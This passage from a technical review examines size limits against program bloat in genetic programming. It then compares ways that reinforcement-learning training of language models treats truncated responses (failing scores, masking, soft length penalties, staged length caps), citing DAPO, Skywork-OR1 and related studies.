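Giving oversized programs zero fitness also leaves fewer possible parents. McPhee and Poli note that when few programs in a generation are fit, the effective size of the population is greatly reduced. They were writing about mutation, which often breaks the one-then-zeros pattern, but an oversized tree can't become a parent either. Crane and McPhee don't report how many of their trees scored 0 for size alone. In the string example, the share was half in the first generation and 9% by the third, so the loss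 of parents may be largest when a population first reaches the limit, or when someone lowers the limit during a run.

It is also uncertain how far the variety of shapes carries over to other problems. With a depth limit of 17, the trees in the last ten generations of a typical run had at least a few branches in almost every position the limit allows. In earlier pictures of populations evolved to fit formulas to data, most trees shared much of their structure and covered only a tiny part of the possible space. Crane and McPhee attribute the difference to the task. But the relationship between size and depth in their runs resembled what other researchers had found on a broader range of problems, which is their main reason to hope that the other results will generalise, at least qualitatively.

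The runs also did not include mutation, which can hold size down by itself. McPhee and Poli calculated how string lengths would change in one-then-zeros with no limit on length, starting from an average of 6.5. With crossover alone, strings of length 31 made up more than 1% of the population by generation 26. When crossover produced only half of the new strings and two kinds of mutation produced the rest, the average length after 50 generations was still within 0.05 of its starting value. A limit of 100 would have almost no effect on a population like that.

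## Limits applied from the start of a run, and limits that move

In the calculation for strings of length 100, a size limit made short programs more common. Dignum and Poli argued in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits* (2008) that this side effect makes programs grow faster in the first generations, and advised users to impose limits later. Other researchers had already reported good results with nearly the opposite policy, a very low limit that applies from the start and rises during the run.

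### Short programs as a cause of growth

Dignum and Poli's argument rests on the crossover-bias theory of bloat. Subtree crossover doesn't change a population's expected average size, but it does change how the sizes spread around that average. Repeated crossover produces many very small trees, balanced by a few very large ones. Without selection, the sizes settle into a fixed distribution. If every operation takes two arguments, a tree with n operations has 2n + 1 nodes, and the share of such trees is

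Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)^(n+1) · p^n.

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends only on the average tree size at the start. Dignum and Poli checked the formula with 20 runs of 100,000 trees each, in which every initial tree had 15 nodes. After 500 generations the average was still 14.5, and the sizes closely matched the prediction. For an average of 15, p is 0.358, so by the formula 18% of trees are single leaves and 48% have seven nodes or fewer.

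Most of these short programs fail to reproduce. In this example, the parents would average 18 nodes if only the single leaves failed to reproduce, and 26 if every tree of up to seven nodes failed. The average program size therefore grows, and crossover then produces more short programs, most of which also fail to reproduce.

Dignum and Poli also tested the theory by interfering with selection. There are few different short programs, so crossover keeps producing the same ones. In runs where all programs had equal fitness, they barred a program from breeding once it had appeared more than a set number of times. Average size rose, and it rose more when they allowed fewer repeats. Even a limit of 200 repeats had a large effect. They then tried the reverse on the Artificial Ant task, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. They used ordinary selection but let programs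 breed only after they had appeared a set number of times, and growth slowed considerably.

These experiments are good evidence that keeping short programs from breeding is enough to make the programs in a population grow, but it is less clear how much of ordinary bloat this explains. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reports that early experiments by Tackett found that growth was proportional to selection pressure and stopped when selection ignored fitness. Both the theory and its rivals predict this. In *Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming*, Silva and Costa (2009) review six theories of bloat and note that all of them depend on selection for fitness, and that several probably complement each other.

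### The first fifteen generations

To see what a limit does to crossover alone, Dignum and Poli gave all programs in the Ant task the same fitness and compared length limits of 25, 50 and 100 nodes with no limit. The limits made short programs more common. They had no formula for the distribution under a limit, but the formula above for runs without one suggests a reason. A limit removes the largest trees, which lowers the average size, and a lower average means a larger share of tiny trees. When the average falls from 15 nodes to 9, the share of single leaves rises from 18% to 25%.

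They then restored selection and switched to 4-bit even parity, a task in which a program must report whether an even number of its four inputs are 1. They tried limits of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes and tracked the mode, the most common program length, averaged over 100 runs. For the first 10 or 15 generations, until the population reached the limit, the mode rose faster under tighter limits, and it rose slowest with no limit. Dignum and Poli concluded that limits at first almost completely defeat their purpose.

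That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. A limit excludes the longest programs, so it can lower the average size even while the mode rises, and computing time depends on the average. Without a limit, a few trees of 500 nodes would add a lot to the computing time of a generation without changing the mode. The result also comes from a single task, and Dignum and Poli do not report whether the faster early growth made the final programs worse.

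### What happened to oversized programs

Dignum and Poli don't state what their system did with a child that was too long. They used the ECJ toolkit, after removing mutation and the depth limit. According to ECJ's current documentation, *Class CrossoverPipeline*, crossover makes a set number of attempts to find two branches it can swap without breaking a limit. If every attempt fails, any parent whose child would be too large goes into the next generation unchanged. This is the parent-return rule that Koza used if the system allows only one attempt, but if it allows more, it redraws the crossover points before returning a parent.

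Dignum and Poli cite the 2005 version of ECJ, which may have differed, but their runs probably returned parents in at least some cases. The parent-return rule could therefore also explain the fast early growth, because it favours large parents and, as Silva and Costa note, makes the population rush towards the limit. A tighter limit would cause more copying and therefore a faster rush. The crossover-bias theory also predicts faster growth under a tighter limit. The runs with equal fitness show that limits increase the supply of short programs, but not that this supply caused the faster growth on parity. Repeating the parity runs with zero fitness for oversized programs would help separate the two causes.

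Silva and Costa suggest comparing these rules in future work. They expect a redraw to be worse than zero fitness, because each new attempt is another chance to create a short, unfit program. The difference may be small if the system picks new parents for every attempt, since long programs then do about as well as they do with zero fitness.

### Imposing a limit late

Dignum and Poli advise starting without a size limit and imposing one only when needed, for example when the average program size passes a set threshold. They report no runs that follow this suggestion. It also leaves open what to do with programs that already exceed the limit when it is imposed.

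Dignum's doctoral thesis, which Poli supervised, takes a different approach called operator equalisation. The user chooses in advance how often the search should sample programs of each length. This controls the sampling of both short and long programs, whereas a size limit directly affects only long ones. According to the thesis, the method can improve performance.

### A limit that rises with the best program

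Silva and Almeida (2003), in *Dynamic Maximum Tree Depth*, kept Koza's fixed depth limit of 17 and added a second, much lower limit that could rise during the run. Each new program goes through the following steps:

1. If it is deeper than 17, the system replaces it with one of its parents.
2. If it is within the lower limit, the system accepts it.
3. If it falls between the two limits, the system measures its fitness. A program that beats the best one found so far in the run gets in, and the lower limit rises to its depth. Otherwise a parent takes its place.

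Suppose the lower limit is 6 and the smallest error so far is 2.0. A program of depth 8 is rejected if its error is 2.1 but accepted if its error is 1.5. Accepting it raises the limit to 8, so any later program of depth 8 or less is allowed, however poor its fitness. Some language-model training also raises its cap in stages, but this genetic programming limit moves only when a program that exceeds it has a smaller error than any program so far.

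Silva and Almeida tried starting depth limits of 6 and 9 on two tasks, finding the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from 21 points and 3-bit even parity. The initial programs had a maximum depth of 6, so under the lower limit no program could exceed that depth unless it was fitter than every earlier program in the run. They ran each setting 30 times, with 500 programs over 50 generations. On both tasks, both settings produced significantly smaller trees than the fixed limit alone, with no significant difference in the best fitness. On parity, starting at 6 also produced significantly smaller trees than starting at 9.

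The drawback was that the populations contained fewer distinct programs, possibly because the system returned parents more often. Silva and Almeida warn that smaller populations may need a higher starting limit for this reason.

### Harder tasks and limits on size

Silva and Costa tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 programs per run, 50 generations and 30 runs of each version. They removed the upper limit of 17 from the dynamic versions, so new records could keep raising the depth limit. They also tried a dynamic limit on the number of nodes. The table gives the share of runs that found a perfect solution. In the multiplexer task, three inputs select which of eight others the program should return.

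| Task | Fixed depth limit of 17 | Dynamic depth limit | Dynamic size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| Artificial Ant | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| 5-bit even parity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11-bit multiplexer | 27% | 10% | 3% |

The dynamic depth limit produced significantly smaller trees than the fixed limit on all four tasks, and best fitness did not differ significantly on any of them. Silva and Costa conclude that the dynamic limit always matched the fixed one. But with 30 runs per task, the comparison could easily miss a moderate loss of fitness. Across the four tasks, 31 of 120 runs found a solution with the fixed limit and 21 of 120 with the dynamic limit. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that the dynamic limit made trees smaller without hurting performance.

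In some versions, the limit could also fall whenever a new best program was shallower than the current limit. These versions had no real advantage, and on the formula-fitting task their best fitness was significantly worse than under the fixed limit.

The dynamic size limit did worse. An earlier version had already made it harder to find good solutions to 3-bit parity. Silva and Costa suspected that populations near the limit had too little freedom, because nearly any added node put a child over it. The new version therefore let two parents within the limit have a child of any size. A child over the limit could stay and breed, but its own children could be no larger than their larger parent.

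This did not solve the problem. On 5-bit parity, all three versions of the size limit ended with significantly worse fitness than the fixed depth limit. The p-values, between 0.005 and 0.009, were just under the threshold of 0.01, and Silva and Costa compared many pairs of methods, so these differences could be due to chance. But the weakness is probably real, because it had also appeared in the earlier experiment, and the size limits did worse on the multiplexer too.

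Silva and Costa found no explanation in the amount of useless code, the diversity of the population, the number of copied parents or the shape of the trees. One possible explanation is that a new best program gives the rest of the population less extra room under a size limit than under a depth limit. Raising a depth limit by one level roughly doubles the size of the largest permitted binary tree, while a size limit rises only to the size of the new best program. New best programs are also rare in parity, because a program's score is its number of errors in 32 cases, so the best score can improve at most 32 times. But average tree sizes under the dynamic depth and size limits did not differ significantly on this task, so a lack of room may not be the whole explanation.

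### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements are compatible, because a population can reach a low limit quickly and still stay smaller than one that grows slowly towards a high limit. Dignum and Poli compared fixed limits with no limit and measured the most common length in the early generations. The studies of dynamic limits used a fixed depth limit of 17 as their baseline and measured average size over the run and best fitness. The dynamic limits may also have caused the rapid early growth that Dignum and Poli describe, but this can't be checked because neither study of dynamic limits reports the most common length.

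Silva and Costa argue that such a rush may speed up the search when the limit is low. On most tasks the good solutions lie beyond the starting limit, and each rise in the limit shows that the newly permitted region contains something better.

The exception for the best program also makes a dynamic limit less harmful than a fixed one. A fixed limit rejects an oversized program regardless of its quality, so the search gets no evidence that more room would help. In the stuck MAX population described earlier, replacing one half of the tree with a copy of the whole tree would have raised the result from 64 to 512. A dynamic limit would have accepted that child, although in the MAX problem the depth limit is part of the task.

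The practical advice conflicts, and neither group directly compared a late limit with an early one. A rough comparison is possible on the formula-fitting task, where the fixed depth limit of 17 acted as a late limit because it caused no copying of parents until later in the run. The dynamic depth limit caused copying throughout, so it acted as an early one. It gave smaller trees with no significant loss of fitness, though fewer of its runs found a solution. This is modest evidence against waiting to apply a limit, provided that the limit can rise, but it doesn't support a tight limit that stays fixed.

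### Runs with no practical limit

Without a cap, programs in ordinary genetic programming runs keep growing. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved populations of 4,000 programs to fit x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². In one run, tree size between generations 10 and 1,000 roughly followed 8.65·g^1.2, where g is the generation. That gives about 140 nodes at generation 10, 950 at generation 50 and 34,000 at generation 1,000. All ten runs reached a technical limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000.

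Over much longer periods, growth can stall or reverse by itself. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) describes a run with 500 programs on a six-input multiplexer task. After 4,000 generations, the trees had between 843 and 328,723 nodes, but the code that affected any program's output occupied only 721 positions near the root. Crossover therefore nearly always changed code that made no difference, and in many generations every program had the same fitness. Selection then picks parents at random, so the average size drifts up or down.

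Langdon estimated the size at which this begins. If a tree has s nodes and c of them matter, a random crossover point has about a c/s chance of hitting one that matters. In a population of N programs, crossover damages about N·c/s children per generation, which drops below one when s exceeds N·c. With 50 programs and about 500 essential nodes, that threshold is about 25,000 nodes. If trees shrink well below this size, crossover does more damage again. The damaged children tend to be smaller than average, so rejecting them raises the average tree size.

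Ten runs with 50 programs and no size limit behaved roughly as expected over 100,000 generations. The largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that run's peak. The median of the average sizes over all runs and generations was about 42,500 nodes. Only two of the ten runs found a perfect program, so most of these populations had stopped growing without solving the task.

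In larger populations, very few less fit children are enough to keep trees growing. In the last 2,819 generations of one of Langdon and Banzhaf's runs with 500 programs, an average of only 0.38 children per generation were less fit than the rest, yet the average tree size doubled. Their larger populations showed no sign that growth would stop altogether. In ten of eleven runs with 48 programs, trees repeatedly grew to tens of millions of nodes and shrank again, although seven runs eventually ran out of memory.

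*Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) extends this work to programs that are sequences of instructions. Over 100,000 generations on a task of predicting a chaotic time series, programs grew to 4 million instructions. Long, fit programs typically withstood both crossover and mutation, as the large multiplexer trees had withstood crossover, but hundreds of improvements still typically appeared late in the runs.

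## DAPO: punishing, masking or gradually penalising overlong responses

In language-model training, the candidates that break the length cap are truncated responses, and the trainer has to decide how to treat them. The usual reference is *DAPO* (March 2025), which describes three options: giving them the failing score, masking them, or applying a soft overlong penalty.

The DAPO project trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had only learned to continue text, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30%. DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same model, and the DAPO researchers attributed the gap partly to noise in the reward.

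### Noise from the failing score

By default, a truncated response got −1, the same as a wrong answer. *DAPO* argues that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Suppose two responses to a problem follow the same correct method. One finishes after 20,000 tokens and gets +1. The other is two lines from the answer when it reaches the cap of 20,480 tokens, and gets −1. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training on the first response makes the method more probable, while training on the second makes it less probable.

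The amount of noise depends on how many truncated responses would have ended in a correct answer, which the paper does not estimate. It does report that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, and a failing score seems right for those.

The failing score also teaches the model to stay under the cap. Yang and colleagues, who used a much tighter cap of 3,072 tokens, found that the truncation rate fell during training. They describe an implicit pressure against long responses, because a truncated response rarely earns a reward, however promising it was before the cutoff. They acknowledge that a larger cap might help models that rely on long reasoning. The pressure is therefore useful if the model should learn to fit the cap, but harmful if the cap is only there to save computing time.

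### How the soft penalty works

The soft overlong penalty does nothing up to 16,384 tokens. In the last 4,096 tokens before the cap, it grows in a straight line:

penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096.

The system adds this negative number to the ordinary reward.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total for a correct answer | Total for a wrong or missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
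| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A truncated response is 20,480 tokens long and normally has no answer, so it scores −2. A correct response of any length scores more than a wrong one, because the largest deduction is 1 and the gap between right and wrong is 2. If the rewards were 1 and 0, as in Yang and colleagues' training, the same deduction would give a correct response at the cap a score of 0, the same as a short wrong one. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* avoids this by rescaling rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, and uses the same 4,096-token band for the length penalty.

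The starting point of the band matters and is easy to get wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses L_cache in its version of the formula for the length where the penalty begins, whereas the original uses it for the width of the band. Putting the original value of 4,096 into the guide's formula would start the penalty at 4,096 tokens, and a response of 15,000 tokens would lose 0.67 instead of nothing (with the penalty's multiplier set to 1).

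*Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, tested ratios of 4:1 and 2:1 between the cap and the length penalty's threshold. For roughly the first 150 training steps, the penalty kept the model from rambling. But the average length also fluctuated widely, and the penalty began to suppress reasoning that the answers needed. The cause may be that the penalty started at too short a length. If the threshold is the length where the penalty begins, deductions started at a quarter or half of the cap, whereas DAPO's start at 80%.

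### One group under three treatments

To see the effect on the other responses, suppose a group of sixteen, the size DAPO uses, has seven short correct responses, one correct response of 18,432 tokens, four short wrong ones and four truncated ones. The table gives the advantage of each kind of response.

| Response | Failing score | Masking | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.01 |
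| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| Wrong, short | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.56 |
| Truncated | −1.00 | 0 | −1.35 |

As in the first section's example, masking changes only the advantage of the truncated responses.

The soft penalty changes every row. Unlike the other two treatments, it distinguishes the long correct response from the short ones. It also reduces the push against a short wrong answer by almost half, because the truncated responses pull the group mean down to −0.28 and widen the spread of rewards.

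Masking truncated responses can still affect the others through the way the system averages the loss. If the eleven short responses average 6,000 tokens, the four truncated ones contain 49% of the group's tokens. The masked loss in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides by the number of tokens in finished responses only, which gives each remaining token nearly twice the weight it would have if the loss were divided by all tokens.

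### Scoring a truncated response below a wrong one

Under the soft penalty, a truncated response scores a total of −2, which is lower than the score for a short wrong answer. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, made this ranking explicit by giving a correct response 1, a wrong one 0, and one that exceeds the limit of about 16,000 tokens −1. They chose these scores because roughly 10% of their model's responses were abnormally long due to excessive repetition.

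Under these scores, a wrong answer is better than its group's average whenever overlong responses outnumber correct ones, so training makes wrong answers more probable. For example, in a group of eight with one correct response, four wrong ones and three overlong ones, the advantages are +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13 respectively (leaving aside a separate reward for brevity). The same happens under DAPO's soft penalty when truncated responses outnumber correct ones by more than two to one, provided that all the finished responses are below the penalty band.

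Tan and colleagues treat a positive advantage for a wrong answer as an error that lowers accuracy, and correct it after computing the advantages. They reduce any such advantage to 0, and raise the advantage of any correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group. One could argue, however, that finishing with a wrong answer is progress for a model that often fails to finish at all.

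Dynamic sampling also gives some protection, because it discards groups with no correct answer. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents an open-source implementation of DAPO, filters groups by accuracy in its example settings, but NVIDIA keeps every group whose rewards differ. If the system adds the length penalty before applying NVIDIA's filter, a group with fifteen short wrong answers and one truncated response passes, and each short answer gets an advantage of +0.26.

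Tan and colleagues' full method cut overlong responses from about 110 in every 1,024 rollouts (10.7%) under plain GRPO to one or two. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the score of −1, because the method also rewards brevity and discourages the model from rechecking an answer it has already found. With the full method, the larger of their two models averaged 71.1% on four mathematics test sets, compared with 71.3% with plain GRPO. On the two hardest sets, it scored 2.3 points lower than plain GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points lower on AIME 2025.

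### What the AIME scores can show

Each row of the results table in *DAPO* adds one change to the row above. The verl project later reported reproductions of the last three rows.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score in *DAPO* | Score in verl's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + masking | 36 | |
| + higher clipping bound | 38 | |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
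| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

The clipping bound limits how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. DAPO increased it from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, so that rare tokens can become more likely with each update. Token-level loss weights every token equally, whereas plain GRPO first averages the loss within each response and so weights every response equally.

Only the first step compares masking directly with the failing score. Each later gain depends on the changes already in place. Token-level loss, for example, gives a truncated response of 20,480 tokens four times the weight of a finished one of 5,120, which magnifies the effect of any rule for truncated responses. The soft penalty might therefore have produced a larger or smaller gain if the researchers had added it after token-level loss.

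The reproductions show that the measured gain from each step is unreliable. In the paper, token-level loss added 1 point and dynamic sampling added 8, but in the reproduction they added 6 and 2. Differences in hardware and software between the runs may explain some of this, but chance probably plays a part too. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The researchers tested each model 32 times on every problem, which averages out chance in the answers but not in the training run.

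The sequence also isn't strictly cumulative. According to verl, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without masking, because masking was "somehow overlapping" with the soft penalty. verl doesn't identify the row at which the researchers dropped masking. If they dropped it when they introduced the penalty, the rise from 38 to 41 measures the effect of replacing masking with the penalty. If they kept both for that row, the −2 given to a truncated response could affect training only through the group's mean and standard deviation. In either case, the row doesn't compare the soft penalty with the failing score alone.

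The paper gives neither the truncation rate nor the distribution of response lengths under the different treatments, so it is unknown whether masking led to more truncation or whether the soft penalty caused many responses to end just below 16,384 tokens, where deductions begin. The graphs of overlong shaping show accuracy and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A separate graph shows the average response length in the full DAPO run.

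Later descriptions of DAPO differ on whether it includes masking. verl leaves it out, and NVIDIA's list of four improvements over GRPO does not include it, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it as a separate component. A team that reports using DAPO may therefore have masked truncated responses, penalised them, or done both.

### The case against masking

The most forceful criticism of masking comes from kalomaze, a pseudonymous practitioner, who argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that it creates a mismatch between training and use. When a user sets a token limit, a response that exceeds it is a failure because the user gets nothing useful from it. Masking treats the same response as though it had never happened, so training doesn't directly discourage the model from producing it.

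On this view, masking and the soft penalty do not overlap, because the penalty makes a short correct response score higher than a long correct one and masking does not. kalomaze accepts that the two could work together if the penalty shortened responses until the mask rarely applied. But the penalty might be too weak for that, and many public implementations omit it.

Masking may also skew training towards easy problems. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so masking removes more of their responses.

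The post's main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open. The Open-R1 team called masking essential to stability, particularly when updating the model several times on the same batch of responses. The team then repeatedly saw rewards rise during training while scores on separate tests fell. They first suspected a mismatch between the training and test problems, or in their difficulty. They later reported that the problem disappeared when they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128.

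kalomaze doubts this explanation, because the published curves don't improve steadily with batch size. On one set of problems, test scores fell with 64 prompts per batch and held with 128. On AIME 2024 they fell with 32, held with 64, and seemed to be heading down again with 128. These are readings of a few noisy curves, and the post concedes that there are too many other differences to prove that masking was at fault. It cites no pair of runs that differ only in masking, which is what it would take to decide between the two explanations. Open-R1 therefore shows that a masked run can go wrong in the way the critics predict, but it is weak evidence that masking was the cause.

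The recommended alternatives are a soft penalty without masking, some preliminary training on shorter responses, or simply keeping the truncated responses as failures.

### Masking as a protection against instability

People usually defend masking by arguing that punishing truncated responses can ruin a training run. *DAPO* reports that masking made training significantly more stable and improved accuracy, and Open-R1 said much the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), from a separate group, also describes training only on finished responses.

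Two comparisons suggest that the benefit of masking depends on the task and the length cap. *Part I* (2025) tested common reinforcement-learning techniques one at a time. It varied the maximum length and found that masking helped on tasks with short and medium reasoning but did little for very long reasoning. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised its cap in stages and found that masking stabilised training under short caps but lowered scores in the last stage, at 32,000 tokens.

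A plausible reason is that the failing score is noisiest when the cap is too short for ordinary sound reasoning. As the cap rises, a larger share of the responses that hit it are probably ones that should have been shorter, so punishing them becomes useful.

### Controlled tests from 2026

The clearest experiment, in *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction, whereas GRPO subtracts the group mean. A trainer can therefore mask truncated responses in two places, when updating the language model and when updating the critic.

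They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 200 coding problems with graded scores, under a cap of 32,768 tokens, and compared three treatments:

| Masking | Result on the coding problems |
|---|---|
| None | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Language model and critic | Reward of finished responses rose, but the truncation rate approached 100% and overall reward stayed low |
| Language model only | Highest reward and least truncation overall, with a spike in truncation and a drop in reward near step 160 |

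The result of masking in both places is close to what kalomaze feared. The model got better at the responses it finished and finished hardly any. Zhou and colleagues also derive this result mathematically. If the critic learns only from finished responses, it predicts their average reward, and the expected update then follows the gradient of

E[R | finished],

which is the average reward R among finished responses. The probability of finishing has no value of its own in this objective. A model that finishes 90% of its responses and gets half of those right solves 45% of its attempts. One that finishes 20% and gets 80% of those right solves only 16%, but training with both masks would prefer it.

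If the critic learns from all responses, the update has a second term:

(mean reward of finished responses − mean reward of all responses) × ∇ log P(finished).

Here P(finished) is the probability that the model finishes its response, and ∇ log P(finished) is the direction of change that raises it. As long as finished responses receive more reward than truncated ones, the term pushes the model towards finishing, even though the truncated responses are masked. The derivation assumes a perfectly accurate critic and treats a whole response as a single action, so the first result may not hold exactly for token-by-token training.

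One objection to masking in GRPO, from kalomaze, is that the group mean includes the truncated responses although the update leaves them out, which kalomaze calls a second bias on top of the first. By the reasoning above, counting them in the mean preserves some pressure to finish. In the earlier group of sixteen, the masked version gives eight correct responses an advantage of +1 and four wrong ones −1, a total of +4 in favour of finished responses. If the mean and standard deviation covered only the twelve finished responses, the advantages would be +0.71 and −1.41, and they would add up to zero. Masking still removes the direct push against truncated responses, which was worth −4 in this group.

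The remaining pressure may not be enough to limit response length. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masking made responses grow faster even though advantages were calculated over the whole group. Responses grew about as fast when just 30% of the truncated responses that met the study's conditions were masked as when all of them were. More masking also made responses less varied.

Masking does not guarantee stability either. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with masking in the language model only, two of three runs collapsed. On mathematics problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens, the same masking at first kept pace with no masking, then collapsed. Its best score on AIME 2024 was 60.7, compared with 64.1 without masking, although it scored higher on the coding test, 13.9 to 12.9. Their final method kept this form of masking but also prevented prompts with very variable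 rewards from dominating the critic's updates, and none of its runs collapsed. The collapses are hard to dismiss, but the small differences in score mean little because most of the main comparisons rest on a single run per method.

These results support kalomaze's worry about rising truncation more than the advice to do almost anything except mask. Keeping every truncated response and scoring it as a failure caused repeated collapses on the coding problems, and masking them in one place worked better on those problems. GRPO has no critic, so its runs may fail for different reasons.

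Masking can also hide a cap that is too low. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many good responses were long and often hit the cap. Masking removed most of the batch, the reward went flat, and the cause was not visible in the loss. The explanation given is that too few responses survived in each group to show any difference in reward. Strictly, this holds only if the mean is taken over the survivors. If the mean covers the whole group, and fourteen of sixteen responses are truncated, two correct survivors still get an advantage of +2.65 each, although the prompt then contributes only two responses to the update. The remedy was to raise the generation limit so that the good long responses could finish.

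## Skywork-OR1 and other runs that raise the cap in stages

In staged training, the trainer starts with a short cap, waits until performance levels off, then raises the cap and continues training the same model. The main purpose is to save computing time. The danger is that giving truncated responses a failing score makes long reasoning less likely in the early stages, although the later stages may need it. A dynamic depth limit in genetic programming rises only when an oversized program beats every earlier one, whereas trainers raise the response cap without knowing what the truncated responses would have achieved.

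Three openly documented projects raised the cap on response length in stages. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three Skywork-OR1 models. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two more models. In the table, K stands for roughly a thousand tokens.

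| Model | First cap | Second cap | Third cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 8K, to step 740 | 16K, to step 1,740 | 32K, to step 2,160 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 16K, to step 660 | 32K, to step 1,320 | |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 16K, to step 760 | 24K, to step 1,130 | |
| DeepScaleR | 8K, to step 1,040 | 16K, to step 1,520 | 24K |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | 16K, to step 1,200 | 32K | |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | 16K | 32K | 48K |

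All six started from models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

### What the short stages save

Luo and colleagues report the largest reduction in computing. DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, and they estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of the same size would have taken at least 70,000. But the estimate assumes about 8,000 steps with a cap of 32K or more. DeepScaleR stopped after about 1,750 steps, less than a quarter as many, and each step took about a quarter as much computing. Shorter responses can explain only the reduction per step. The smaller number of steps is probably due in large part to the starting model, which could already reason.

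He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same 7B starting model twice with the same settings, once with a 16K cap throughout and once with an 8K cap that rose to 16K at step 540. Both runs levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run needed roughly 500 steps after the change to catch up, but it saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on their 7B model, comparing a 32K cap throughout with a 16K cap later raised to 32K. The single-stage run was competitive in accuracy. They preferred stages because training was faster, and because the staged model might do better when a user limits its number of tokens.

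In both comparisons, staged training reached about the same accuracy with less compute, so neither is evidence that it produces a better final model.

### Skywork-OR1 under the 8K cap

Skywork-OR1 used the zero-score rule. An 8K cap truncated about 40% of responses when Skywork-OR1-Math-7B began training. In *FastCuRL*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found from DeepScaleR's training logs that its cap cut off about 42% of responses at the start of the first stage.

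The accuracy of Skywork's training responses rose from the beginning, but for the first 100 steps this was mostly because fewer of them ran into the cap. Among finished responses, accuracy fell sharply during those steps and then recovered slightly. He and colleagues explain the two movements by splitting the average reward on a problem into two factors:

average reward = P(finished) × accuracy of finished responses.

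If the model finishes 60% of its responses to a problem and gets 70% of those right, its average reward is 0.42. If it learns to finish 90%, the average rises to 0.54 even if the accuracy of finished responses drops to 60%. When 40% of responses are truncated, learning to finish is probably the easiest improvement.

Accuracy may have fallen without the model reasoning any worse. Harder problems usually take longer, so as more responses fitted under the cap, more of the finished ones would have been attempts at hard problems. Rushed reasoning would produce the same fall, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the training curves alone.

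After the 8K stage, He and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K tokens. It scored about as well as the starting model, but its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. So the starting model had been using more than twice as many tokens as it needed for that score, and training under the short cap had removed the excess.

In the later stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy rose with them. The finished model scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, up from 55.5% for the starting model, and 52.3% on AIME 2025, up from 39.2%.

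DeepScaleR's first stage probably worked in much the same way. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the page that accompanies the released model, reports that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 22.9% to 33% under the 8K cap. But Luo and colleagues list the starting model at 28.8% in their final comparison. The lower figure presumably reflects answers that the 8K cap cut off. If so, more than half of the ten-point gain could have come from learning to finish within the cap.

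### Masking in the first stage

If 40% of responses get a failing score because of the cap, many of those scores may be wrong. He and colleagues therefore tested whether masking would give the model a better start. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the starting model for both of their 7B models, under a cap of 8K, with 256 prompts per step and sixteen responses per prompt. They compared three treatments, and reported the results mainly as curves:

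| Truncated responses | Truncation rate | Accuracy of all responses | Accuracy of finished responses | AIME 2024 with 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing score, no masking | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first | Same for all three |
| Masked, but counted in the group's mean and standard deviation | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply at first | Same for all three |
| Masked, and left out of the mean and standard deviation | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose | Same for all three |

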